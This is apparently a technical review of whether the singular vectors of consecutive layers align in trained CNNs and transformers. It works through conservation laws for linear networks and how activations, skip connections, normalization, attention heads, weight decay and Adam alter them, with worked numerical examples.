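# Measuring singular subspace overlap between consecutive layers in trained CNNs and transformers

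## Singular vectors and what linear networks predict

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers, each of which mostly multiplies what it receives by a matrix of learned weights. The matrix amplifies some input directions more than others and maps those it amplifies to particular output directions. Research on singular subspace overlap between consecutive layers measures how closely one layer's most amplified output directions match the input directions that the next layer amplifies most.

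In deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity between them, gradient descent tends to align the output singular vectors of each layer with the input singular vectors of the next. Gradient descent is the training rule that repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image models whose layers slide small filters across a picture, are not linear, and neither are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Whether the same alignment occurs in them has to be measured, and testing for it requires knowing exactly what the linear theory predicts and under what conditions.

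### Reading and writing directions

The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives "reading" and "writing" an exact meaning by factoring any matrix as W = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. The columns of U, the left singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. An input along the i-th column of V comes out along the i-th column of U, scaled by σᵢ, so the matrix reads from V and writes to U. The first k columns of either V or U span a top-k singular subspace.

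The matrix W₁ with rows (3, −1.6) and (4, 1.2) sends the input (1, 0) to (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). It sends (0, 1) to (−1.6, 1.2), which has length 2 and direction (−0.8, 0.6), perpendicular to the first output. The singular values are therefore 5 and 2, the reading directions are the two coordinate axes, and the strongest writing direction is (0.6, 0.8).

A second layer W₂ follows W₁ and also has singular values 5 and 2. If its rows are (3, 4) and (−1.6, 1.2), it amplifies inputs along (0.6, 0.8) the most. This is also the direction of W₁'s largest output, so the product W₂W₁ has singular values 25 and 4. If the right singular directions of W₂ are turned by 90 degrees, so that its rows become (−4, 3) and (1.2, 1.6), the product has singular values 10 and 10, even though each layer's own singular values are unchanged. If u₁ is the top left singular vector of W₁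 and v₂ is the top right singular vector of W₂, then |v₂ᵀu₁| is 1 before the turn and 0 after it.

The SVD of W is not unique. Flipping the signs of a left singular vector and its corresponding right singular vector together leaves W unchanged. If two singular values are equal, rotating their left vectors and right vectors together, each pair within its own plane, also leaves W unchanged. Comparisons between layers therefore use absolute values or squares of inner products, and often use whole subspaces instead of single vectors.

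### A quantity that training conserves

Consider a network that computes W₂W₁x, and a loss (the error that training reduces) that depends on the product W = W₂W₁. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to W. By the chain rule, the gradient is W₂ᵀG for the first layer and GW₁ᵀ for the second. Gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then moves the weights by

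dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG,  dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ.

Multiply the equation for W₁ by W₁ᵀ from the right, and the equation for W₂ by W₂ᵀ from the left. Both right-hand sides become −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ, so

(dW₁/dt)W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀ(dW₂/dt).

Add to each side its own transpose. The left side turns into the time derivative of W₁W₁ᵀ, the right side into that of W₂ᵀW₂, and hence

d/dt (W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂) = 0.

The data and the loss enter only through G, which has cancelled. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, used this argument for linear networks of any depth. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, showed that the law holds for any two consecutive layers with no activation function between them, even if the rest of the network is nonlinear. With a common nonlinear activation such as ReLU between the layers, only a weaker law about the size of each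 neuron's weights holds.

Suppose the conserved difference is zero at the start. Then W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ at every later moment, a condition called balancedness. Inserting the two decompositions gives

V₂(Σ₂ᵀΣ₂)V₂ᵀ = U₁(Σ₁Σ₁ᵀ)U₁ᵀ.

Both sides are eigendecompositions of the same symmetric matrix. Its eigenvalues are unique, so the two layers have the same nonzero singular values. Its eigenvectors are unique up to sign wherever an eigenvalue occurs once, so V₂ = U₁ up to signs and rotations among equal singular values. For the matched pair in the example, W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ both have rows (11.56, 10.08) and (10.08, 17.44). For the turned second layer, W₂ᵀW₂ has rows (17.44, −10.08) and (−10.08, 11.56), which give the same eigenvalues, 25 and 4, but different eigenvectors.

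A network's initial balance depends on the scale of its initial weights. If they are near zero, both products are tiny, so their difference is too, and it stays tiny as the weights grow. At the larger scales common in practice, two independent random layers have products that differ by about as much as the products themselves. Gradient flow preserves this difference, so it becomes smaller relative to the weights only if they grow. Weight decay, a standard addition to training that steadily shrinks all weights, makes the difference decay as e^(−2λt), where λ is the decay rate.

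Real training also takes steps of finite size. One step of size η changes the difference by η²(W₂ᵀGGᵀW₂ − W₁GᵀGW₁ᵀ), which is small for small steps but can accumulate. Du and colleagues proved that, when factoring a low-rank matrix into two factors, step sizes that shrink somewhat faster than 1/√t keep the factors close to balance.

### Why strong directions grow faster

Once the facing singular vectors match, the network splits into separate channels, one per direction, and the strengths along each channel simply multiply. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved this case for two weight matrices, squared error and inputs whose components are uncorrelated with equal variance. The correlations between inputs and targets form a matrix, and each of its singular values s measures the strength of one input-output pattern to be learned.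 If the first layer carries that pattern with strength a and the second with strength b, then

τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each layer grows at a rate proportional to the strength of the other. The difference a² − b² stays constant, which is the conservation law again for a single channel.

If both strengths start at the same small value, their product u = ab obeys τ du/dt = 2u(s − u). Over time, u follows an S-shaped curve, with a long plateau and then a fast rise. A pattern of strength s takes about (τ/s)·ln(s/ε) to learn when u starts at a small ε, so stronger patterns are learned first. If u starts at 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 reaches half its final value after about 1.04τ, and a pattern of strength 1 after about 3.45τ.

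This exact solution requires each layer's output singular vectors to match the next layer's input singular vectors at the start of training. Under the full equations, from other starting weights, the parts of the two layers that serve the same pattern pull each other towards a common direction in the space of hidden units, while parts that serve different patterns push each other towards right angles. In simulations from small random weights, Saxe and colleagues found learning curves close to those of the exact solution. A network with tanh activations followed similar curves on the same task, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem.

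Depth sharpens the effect. In a balanced network of N layers whose product has a singular value σ, each layer has strength σ^(1/N) along that channel. The gradient that reaches one layer has passed through the other N − 1 layers, which multiplies it by σ^((N−1)/N). The resulting change in that layer passes through the same N − 1 layers again on its way to the output, which contributes the same factor a second time. Summing over the layers gives N·σ^(2−2/N). Arora, Cohen and Hazan derived the equation of motion for the whole product matrix, and from it Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, obtained the law for each singular value:

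dσ/dt = −N·σ^(2−2/N)·⟨G, uvᵀ⟩,

with u and v the singular vectors of the product that belong to σ, and ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ the component of the gradient along them. With one layer the factor is 1 and size makes no difference. With two layers, a singular value of 1 moves 100 times as fast as one of 0.01 under an equal gradient component; with three layers, about 464 times as fast.

Arora, Hu and colleagues trained networks of depth 1, 2 and 3 to complete a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,000 known entries. In deeper networks, small singular values changed more slowly and large ones faster, and the solutions had effectively lower rank. The same dynamics can shorten training, and the *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) present inserting extra linear layers as a practical way to speed up training in nonlinear networks too.

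If a network starts only roughly balanced, its layers should match best along their strongest singular directions, because these have grown large relative to the initial difference. Weak directions may still be aligned more or less at random, which is a good reason to compare top-k subspaces rather than the full sets of singular vectors.

### Alignment as a limit of training

Balancedness has to hold at the start. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, needed no such condition, and reached a match between layers by letting training run forever. Their network has any number of linear layers and a single output number, whose sign sorts the input into one of two classes. They make three assumptions:

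- The data are linearly separable, meaning that some flat boundary through the origin puts every example on its correct side.
- The loss has a continuous derivative, falls strictly towards zero as an answer becomes more confidently right, and grows without bound as it becomes more confidently wrong. The logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, qualifies.
- At the starting weights the gradient is not zero, and the loss is no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero.

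Under gradient flow, the loss then goes to zero and the norm of every weight matrix goes to infinity. Each matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix, with a single input direction and a single output direction. The first layer's output direction aligns with the second layer's input direction, so |v₂ᵀu₁| → 1, and the same holds for every later pair of consecutive layers. They proved basically the same results for ordinary gradient descent, given a smooth loss with bounded slope and step sizes that shrink as the weights grow.

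The conservation law does most of the work in the proof. The last layer has a single output, so it is a single row and has rank one. The layer below it must agree with it up to a fixed matrix left over from initialization, and so on down the stack. Separable data have no finite best fit, because larger weights always lower the loss a little further, so the weights grow without limit and the fixed leftovers stop mattering. For two layers the bound is

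(v₂ᵀu₁)² ≥ 1 − (D + ‖W₁(0)‖² + ‖W₂(0)‖²) / ‖W₂‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value and D collects the imbalance at the start. If the bracket comes to 6, the bound guarantees a squared overlap of 0.9 once the largest singular value of W₂ passes about 7.75.

In an exactly balanced network, all facing singular vectors match at every moment of gradient flow, for any differentiable loss and any number of outputs. Ji and Telgarsky's theorem covers only the top pair, and only in the limit, and it requires the weights to diverge. With squared loss, the weights can converge to finite values, and any initial imbalance remains. The last layer of a network with many outputs need not have rank one. An image classifier with a thousand classes, trained for a finite time, meets neither result's conditions exactly.

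Ji and Telgarsky also ran a preliminary check on AlexNet, an early CNN, which they trained on the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. For the last three layers, they tracked the largest singular value divided by the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared singular values. The ratio was well above the minimum that each matrix's shape permits, and they interpreted this as a reduced form of alignment. That interpretation seems generous, because the ratio measures how far a single layer concentrates its strength in one direction and does not compare one layer with the next. The minimum is also a lenient baseline, since the ratio for a large square matrix of random Gaussian numbers is already about twice that value.

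### Where linear networks fail to align

The data can also break the match, even in networks without nonlinear activations. In *Balancedness and Alignment are Unlikely in Linear Neural Networks*, Radhakrishnan, Bernstein, Uhler and colleagues (2020) found that alignment persists in linear networks with several outputs only for special data. They count two consecutive layers as aligned if their singular value decompositions can be written so that U₁ = V₂, with the singular values in any order and of either sign. The singular values of the two layers need not agree, so alignment is a weaker condition than balancedness. Alignment is an "invariant" of training, in their sense, if gradient descent from some starting point reaches zero error, keeps the network aligned at every step, and leaves the singular vectors between the layers unchanged.

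The training inputs are the columns of a matrix X, and the targets are the columns of Y. According to the theorem, for three or more square layers and squared loss, alignment is an invariant exactly when there are orthogonal matrices U and V for which UᵀYXᵀV and VᵀXXᵀV are both diagonal. Roughly, the directions along which the inputs vary must also be the directions along which they predict the targets. A network that learns to reproduce its input (Y = X) satisfies this condition, and so does one that factors a given matrix (X = I). Ordinary regression and classification data generally do not. But if the network has a single output and gradient descent can bring the loss to zero, layers that start aligned and rank one stay aligned, whatever the data.

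This seems to contradict the conservation law, which holds for all data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to the finite steps of gradient descent. That partly explains it, but much also depends on whether the layers' strengths match. Suppose two layers share their facing singular vectors but have different strengths, so that W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ is a fixed nonzero matrix. If the layers are still aligned later, this matrix must be diagonal in the basis they share at that time. When its eigenvalues are all distinct, only one basis diagonalizes it, so the shared directions cannot turn. Data that require them to turn will break the alignment, even under gradient flow. When the layers are exactly balanced, the difference is zero, which is diagonal in every basis, so the facing vectors can rotate together. The theorem is therefore compatible with layers staying nearly balanced under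 small steps, but it shows that alignment is fragile when the strengths don't match.

A further theorem covers layers with constrained weights, so it applies more directly to CNNs. Suppose every layer comes from a linear family of k × k matrices with r free parameters, where r < k − 1, and there are at least k training examples in general position. If the network fits these examples exactly, and at least one of its layers is not a multiple of the identity, then the network is not aligned. An aligned network with zero error would need a first layer that shares singular vectors with the least-squares solution YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, and a family with so few parameters can supply those vectors only for a vanishing share of possible datasets. A 3 × 3 convolutional filter on an m × m image has r = 9 and k = m², so the theorem applies to a network trained to reproduce its input when the images are at least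 4 × 4 and there are at least m² of them.

The theorem rules out a perfect match but gives no upper bound below one, so an overlap of 0.99 would be consistent with it. It also doesn't cover the typical layer of a modern CNN, which handles many channels at once. A layer with c channels in and c channels out has 9c² free weights and acts on cm² numbers, so the condition r < k − 1 requires 9c to be smaller than about m². A layer with 64 channels would need feature maps of at least 25 × 25, and the deeper layers of common image networks have more channels and smaller maps.

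Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran experiments on linear networks with two hidden layers. They scored alignment as the average dot product between corresponding columns of U in one layer and V in the next, where 1 means perfect alignment. On random regression data with nine inputs and nine targets, a network that started out aligned did not stay aligned, as the theorem predicts. They then trained networks on a linearly separable subset of 256 handwritten digits from MNIST, once with squared loss and once with cross-entropy. Alignment did not persist under either loss, although the theorem covers only squared loss. It also did not persist in two constrained networks outside the conditions of the theorem on constrained layers. One factored a 4 × 4 matrix using layers constant along each diagonal, and the other was a convolutional network that learned to reproduce a single MNIST image.

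These runs show that alignment can break without nonlinearity, but they are less informative about how much alignment remains. The score weights weak and strong directions equally. It also compares columns one at a time, so it can fall when two singular values swap order, even if their singular vectors still span the same subspace. The MNIST networks could therefore have lost alignment on this score and still matched well in their top few directions, where linear theory predicts the best match.

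### Three measurements under one name

Papers on trained networks use the word "alignment" for several measurements, and results about one do not carry over to the others. Write-read overlap compares the left singular vectors of one matrix with the right singular vectors of the next matrix applied to the signal. High overlap means that the later layer responds most strongly to the output directions that the earlier layer amplifies most. All the results above use this measure, comparing U₁ with V₂.

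Same-side continuity compares the same kind of singular vector, right with right or left with left, in two matrices that play the same role in adjacent layers. It measures whether neighbouring layers read from similar directions, or write to similar ones, and the two matrices need not feed into each other. The small example shows how much it can differ from write-read overlap. In the balanced pair, |v₂ᵀu₁| is 1, but the top reading directions of the two layers, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), have a dot product of only 0.6. If both layers are instead copies of W₁, their reading directions are identical but |v₂ᵀu₁| is 0.6.

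Jacobian overlap compares whole blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up large networks. A block's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input, evaluated at a particular input. For a block that is a single linear layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix. In other blocks, it depends on the weights, the state of the activations, and any connections that bypass the weights, so its singular vectors can change from one input to the next. High overlap between the Jacobians of neighbouring blocks may come from any of these. Balancedness constrains the weights where one matrix's output becomes the next one's input, so only write-read overlap tests the linear prediction directly.

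## What activations, skip connections, normalization and attention do to the prediction

In a linear network, W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant under gradient flow. If it starts at zero, the left singular vectors of W₁ match the right singular vectors of W₂. Trained CNNs and transformers have an activation function, a skip connection or a normalization layer between most pairs of consecutive matrices. Each of these changes the gradients, so less of W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ stays constant. Attention heads are the main exception, because they contain pairs of matrices that multiply each other directly.

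### ReLU preserves only the diagonal

ReLU, a very common activation in image networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Let z = W₁x be the input to a hidden layer's ReLUs, with one number per neuron. Let dᵢ be 1 if neuron i is active (zᵢ > 0) and 0 otherwise, so that the neuron outputs dᵢzᵢ, and let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. The gradient reaches W₁ only through active neurons, and W₂ receives only the outputs of active neurons. Gradient flow therefore gives

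[(dW₁/dt)W₁ᵀ]ᵢⱼ = −E[dᵢgᵢzⱼ],  [W₂ᵀ(dW₂/dt)]ᵢⱼ = −E[dⱼgᵢzⱼ],

where E is the average over the training examples. In a linear network every dᵢ is 1 and the two expressions are equal. With ReLU, adding the transposes and subtracting leaves

d/dt (W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂)ᵢⱼ = −E[(dᵢ − dⱼ)(gᵢzⱼ − gⱼzᵢ)].

The right-hand side is zero when i = j. The i-th diagonal entry of W₁W₁ᵀ is the squared length of neuron i's incoming weights, and that of W₂ᵀW₂ is the squared length of its outgoing weights. The difference between the two stays constant for every hidden neuron, as Du and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. An off-diagonal entry can change whenever an example activates one neuron of the pair and not the other.

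In a convolutional layer, channels take the place of neurons. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved that two convolutional layers with a ReLU between them have exactly one independent conserved quantity per hidden channel. A network with 64 hidden channels therefore has 64 of them, whereas a linear network with 64 hidden units conserves a symmetric matrix with 2,080 independent entries.

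The derivation also requires that the activation's output equal its slope times its input. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in many transformers, lacks this property, so even the diagonal law fails. Gated MLP blocks, as in the Llama language models, keep part of this law. Each hidden unit in these blocks multiplies a linear signal by a separate nonlinear gate. The same calculation shows that the difference between the squared length of the weights that produce the linear signal and that of the unit's outgoing weights stays constant.

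A constant diagonal constrains directions very little. Take two hidden neurons with

W₁W₁ᵀ = [[1, a], [a, 1]],  W₂ᵀW₂ = [[1, −a], [−a, 1]],  0 < a < 1.

Both neurons have incoming and outgoing weights of length 1, so each is balanced. Both matrices have eigenvalues 1 + a and 1 − a. The eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue is (1, 1)/√2 for W₁W₁ᵀ, which is the first layer's strongest output direction, and (1, −1)/√2 for W₂ᵀW₂, which is the second layer's strongest input direction. These directions are perpendicular, so |v₂ᵀu₁| = 0. With a = 0.6, one such pair is W₁ with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and W₂ with rows (1, −0.6) and (0, 0.8).

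Low rank does little to restore the prediction. If W₁ produces outputs only along u and W₂ responds only to inputs along v, balanced neurons require |uᵢ| = |vᵢ| for every i but leave the signs free. Depending on the signs, u and v can coincide or be nearly perpendicular. The example does not show that training leads to such states, and a ReLU network could still align for some reason other than a conservation law.

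*Flag Varieties* (2026) distinguishes between matching individual singular vectors and matching the subspaces they span. It reports that nonlinearity generically obstructs an exact match between vectors, while matching subspaces remain possible and stable. However, these subspaces are the full ranges of the two layers, which match automatically when both layers are square and full-rank. The condition is a constraint only when the layers have low rank.

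### What carries over from the linear theorems

Le and Jegelka (2022), in *Training invariances and the low-rank phenomenon*, worked out how much of the linear theory holds in ReLU networks. They considered two-class problems, networks with one output and no bias terms, and a phase of training in which no weight changes sign. If two neurons in a layer are active on the same training examples, their off-diagonal entry stays constant too, because dᵢ − dⱼ is zero on every example. If a group of neurons stays active on all examples, the whole matrix law holds for their rows and columns. Such neurons behave linearly on the training set, so this is a limited extension of the linear result. Le and Jegelka also showed that the law fails for the full matrix of a general ReLU layer.

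A stronger result holds for the last layers of the network. If any feedforward ReLU network ends in several fully connected layers with no activations between them, and the weights of these layers grow without limit, the layers align as in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem. When the last layers also include linear convolutions or residual blocks, the result gives only a lower bound on how much a layer concentrates its strength in one direction, and each residual block in between can weaken the bound by a factor of 8.

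Le and Jegelka offered this bound as an explanation for the "reduced alignment" that Ji and Telgarsky reported in AlexNet. The theorem's assumptions only loosely match that experiment, because the theorem requires a single output and linear final layers, while CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the standard AlexNet has ReLUs between its fully connected layers.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes r + f(r) instead of f(r). Transformers consist of long chains of such blocks, as do ResNets, the CNNs that popularized this design. Each block adds its output f(r) to the running vector r, which is called the residual stream.

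A skip connection doesn't change the conservation laws within its block. r + f(r) has the same derivative with respect to the block's weights as f(r), and the laws hold whatever gradient arrives from later layers. Marcotte and colleagues proved that, in a deep residual network, the laws involving only one block's weights are exactly the laws of that block in isolation.

Between blocks the situation is different. Let A be the last matrix of one block, B the first matrix of the next, and h the input to A. The stream goes from r to r + Ah, and B reads the sum. If no activation follows the addition, A and B would obey the full matrix law in a network without skip connections. With them, the gradient at A's output has two parts: Bᵀδ, which comes back through B, and s, which comes back along the skip connection around B. Multiplying out as before gives

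(dA/dt)Aᵀ − Bᵀ(dB/dt) = E[Bᵀδrᵀ] − E[s(Ah)ᵀ].

The first term on the right comes from signal that B reads but A did not write, and the second from gradient that reaches A without passing through B. Neither term is zero in general. In a network with dozens of blocks, the first term could be large because other blocks wrote most of what B reads.

This calculation rules out one particular law, but Marcotte and colleagues proved more generally that no quantity depending only on A and B stays constant for every dataset and starting point, apart from trivial constants. Their proof assumes squared error and, for convolutions, filters as large as the image, so it does not strictly cover the 3 × 3 filters of ordinary ResNets. A numerical search in networks with two residual blocks also found no laws beyond those of the separate blocks, except when the stream was a single number. Jeong, Paeng and Suh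 (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, take the theorem to mean that nothing prevents the directions between blocks from drifting.

If the skip connection multiplies r by a learned matrix, a version of the law holds again. Le and Jegelka showed that, for stably active neurons, the matrix formed by placing A and its block's skip matrix side by side balances against the one formed by stacking B on the next block's skip matrix. The usual skip connection is a fixed identity, so it has no weights to include in the balance.

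In a transformer, the MLP block has an activation between its two matrices, and the path from one block to the next has a skip connection around both matrices. The guarantee for linear networks therefore doesn't apply to either pair.

### Inside an attention head

An attention head moves information between tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. A query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K map each token's vector to a smaller query vector and key vector, often with 64 or 128 dimensions. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. A value matrix W_V also maps each token's vector to a smaller value vector. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and an output matrix W_O maps the average back to the residual stream.

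The score for tokens x and y is (W_Qx)ᵀ(W_Ky) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)y. Softmax acts only afterwards, so the loss depends on the two matrices only through their product. The averaging mixes tokens but treats every coordinate alike, so W_V and W_O also enter only through the product W_OW_V. Both pairs are two-layer linear networks as far as the conservation argument is concerned, and gradient flow keeps

W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ and W_VW_Vᵀ − W_OᵀW_O

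constant. Marcotte and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a layer with a single head has no other laws. The same quantities stay constant for each head of a multi-head layer, where they left open whether further laws exist. They also trained a transformer on film reviews with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. In the first head of the first layer, the query-key difference drifted in proportion to the square of the step size, as their theory predicts.

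If the value-output difference is zero, the left singular vectors of W_V match the right singular vectors of W_O, so write-read overlap inside the head is perfect. For queries and keys, the vectors to compare are the left singular vectors of both matrices, because the product contains W_Q transposed. All these vectors lie in the head's own low-dimensional space. The law does not constrain the residual-stream directions that the head reads from or writes to, so it does not predict whether a later head reads what an earlier one wrote.

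The query-key law is also weaker in many recent language models because they encode word order with rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys within two-dimensional planes by angles that depend on position. The score becomes xᵀW_QᵀRW_Ky, where R depends on the distance between the tokens. Repeating the calculation with R in the product leaves one constant per plane, the total squared length of its two query rows minus that of its two key rows. The value-output law is unchanged because values are not rotated.

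### Normalization layers and their gains

Normalization layers rescale their inputs to a standard size and usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Marcotte and colleagues left normalization out of their transformer analysis, but a scaling argument gives its main effects.

Batch normalization, the usual kind in CNNs, standardizes each channel over a batch of images. If it follows a convolution, doubling all of a channel's incoming weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The gradient therefore has no component along those weights, and gradient flow keeps their length fixed however the outgoing weights change. The outgoing weights are instead balanced against the channel's gain γ and offset β. If a ReLU follows the normalization, γ² + β² minus the squared length of the outgoing weights stays constant. This conserved quantity doesn't include the incoming weight matrix, whose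 singular vectors an overlap measurement would use.

Marcotte and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual CNN, on CIFAR-10 for 50 steps, without momentum or weight decay, using ten random seeds for each learning rate. The difference between the squared norms of two consecutive convolutional layers in the first block stayed nearly constant, with an error that grew as the square of the learning rate. The standard ResNet-18 has batch normalization after every convolution, which would keep each of the two norms nearly constant by itself. The same result could then appear without any balance between the layers.

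Transformers mostly use LayerNorm or its simpler variant RMSNorm, which rescale each token's whole vector. In most current language models, the norm is applied just before a block reads from the residual stream, so its gains γ multiply the input coordinates of the block's reading matrix W. The effective matrix is then W·diag(γ), and its right singular vectors generally differ from those of W when the gains are unequal.

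In the matched pair from the linear theory, W₂ has rows (3, 4) and (−1.6, 1.2), and its top reading direction is (0.6, 0.8). Gains of 2 and 0.5 change the rows to (6, 2) and (−3.2, 0.6), and the top reading direction to about (0.97, 0.22). The overlap with W₁'s top writing direction drops from 1 to 0.76. Overlap computed from raw weights can therefore differ considerably from overlap computed from the matrices actually applied to the signal. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes anything earlier blocks wrote along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) before it reaches the next matrix.

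The laws inside an attention head still hold under this kind of normalization, because it acts before W_Q, W_K and W_V. Some models also normalize the queries and keys, which puts a nonlinear step inside the query-key product, so the matrix law for that pair no longer holds.

### Weight decay, Adam and large steps

Weight decay adds −λW to the motion of each weight matrix W. Where the linear law holds, the terms from the loss cancel as before. The imbalance Δ = W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ then obeys

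dΔ/dt = −2λW₁W₁ᵀ + 2λW₂ᵀW₂ = −2λΔ,

and so Δ(t) = e^(−2λt)Δ(0). Marcotte and colleagues proved a general version, in which every law that holds without weight decay has a counterpart with it. The differences between a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing squared norms therefore shrink at the same rate, and so do the differences inside attention heads.

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the imbalance halves about every ln 2/(2ηλ) steps. A learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, common choices for CNNs, give a half-life of about 6,900 steps. A learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, typical of language models, would give about 11,600 steps if the law applied to their optimizer.

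Weight decay can improve overlap because the old imbalance fades while the gradient of the loss keeps regrowing useful weights, and the gradient contributes equally to W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂. If the gradient were zero, both products would shrink at the same rate as their difference and no singular vector would move, so a shrinking imbalance alone does not produce alignment. In ReLU networks, the gradient's contributions are equal only on the diagonal. The two-neuron example has no diagonal imbalance for weight decay to remove, and its top directions are still perpendicular.

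The exponential law also depends on the optimizer. Adam, the standard optimizer for transformers, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so the loss terms of the two layers no longer cancel. They don't cancel under AdamW either, which uses the same rescaled gradient and applies weight decay separately. Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically for conserved quantities under a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. They found none for two-layer linear networks or attention layers, except when each matrix is a single number.

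Finite steps also add drift. For SGD with bounded gradients, Marcotte and colleagues bounded the expected drift by a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes. At a fixed learning rate, this bound grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Near-balance may still arise without an exact law. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) considers two matrices that multiply each other directly, with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of their squared weights. It proves that they are exactly balanced wherever the gradient of the penalized loss vanishes. When they are balanced, the penalty equals λ times the sum of the product's singular values (its nuclear norm), and penalizing this sum removes weak directions. For example, a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs and enough hidden units learns a pattern of strength s with strength s − λ,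 and does not retain patterns weaker than λ.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer with AdamW on a task that requires recalling pairs of tokens. The value-output imbalance fell towards zero at every nonzero weight decay strength, and it fell faster when the decay was stronger. They found the same pattern for queries and keys. So AdamW can bring a head close to balance, at least in a small model.

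Their evidence from a large model seems weaker. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, the squared row norms of W_Q and W_K mostly agreed, as did the squared row norms of W_V and column norms of W_O. But these norms are only the diagonal, on which the two-neuron example is balanced too. The nuclear norm of each head's products also came very close to its upper bound, half the sum of the squared weights. Exact equality would imply exact balance, but near-equality may be only weak evidence of it. With a = 0.3, the two-neuron example reaches 95% of the bound although its top directions are perpendicular. Two independent random matrices of equal overall size, each with the 128 × 4,096 shape of a LLaMA 2 head, would reach about 99%. Comparing the singular vectors directly would be more informative.

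The effect of weight decay on rank depends on the setup. In 125-million-parameter language models, Kobayashi and colleagues found that stronger decay on the attention weights lowered the rank of both attention products, and that the common value of 0.1 already did so noticeably. An attention decay of 0.1 also gave the lowest perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for every decay strength they tried on the MLP weights, though by small margins. The more recent *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that a decay of 0.1 left the attention products close to full rank, and that halving the rank of the query-key product required a decay of 1.0.

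### Aligning weights with gradients instead of neighbours

Another line of work compares a layer's singular vectors with directions computed from the network's gradients. It began with the "neural feature ansatz" of *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022). For a layer with weights W, if g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's input, the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is the mean of ggᵀ over the training examples. Its top eigenvectors are the input directions to which the output is most sensitive. According to the ansatz, WᵀW becomes proportional to a power of the AGOP during training.

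In linear networks this follows from balancedness. With two layers, the first layer's AGOP is W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁. Replacing W₂ᵀW₂ with W₁W₁ᵀ gives (W₁ᵀW₁)², so W₁ᵀW₁ is the AGOP to the power 1/2. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves that the power is 1/L for L layers, and that with weight decay the relation also emerges from unbalanced starting weights. The paper also constructs nonlinear networks that fit their training data arbitrarily well but violate the relation.

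Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explained why the relation often holds approximately in nonlinear networks. The AGOP equals WᵀKW, where K is the corresponding average for gradients with respect to the layer's output before the activation. Apart from the effect of the eigenvalues, a high correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP means that W's left singular vectors, its writing directions, line up with the eigenvectors of K. In a network trained on a toy problem that depends on five input coordinates, the correlation was 0.93. When they gave K random eigenvectors but kept its eigenvalues, the correlation fell to 0.53. The directions therefore matter, but eigenvalues alone can account for a correlation of 0.53.

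On each example, gradient descent changes W by a multiple of the gradient at the layer's output times the transposed input, so every change produces output along the same gradients that make up K. Beaglehole and colleagues checked this by replacing W in both matrices with its change since initialization. The correlation was then close to 1 early in training, and consistently higher than the correlation for the full weights in fully connected networks, a VGG-11 CNN and a small GPT model. In most settings the two correlations converged as the learned changes outgrew the initial weights.

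This explanation doesn't assume balance or linear layers. K contains the next layer's weights, but they are filtered through the activations and combined with everything further downstream. A layer can therefore write along directions that matter for the output even if the next matrix responds most strongly to other directions.

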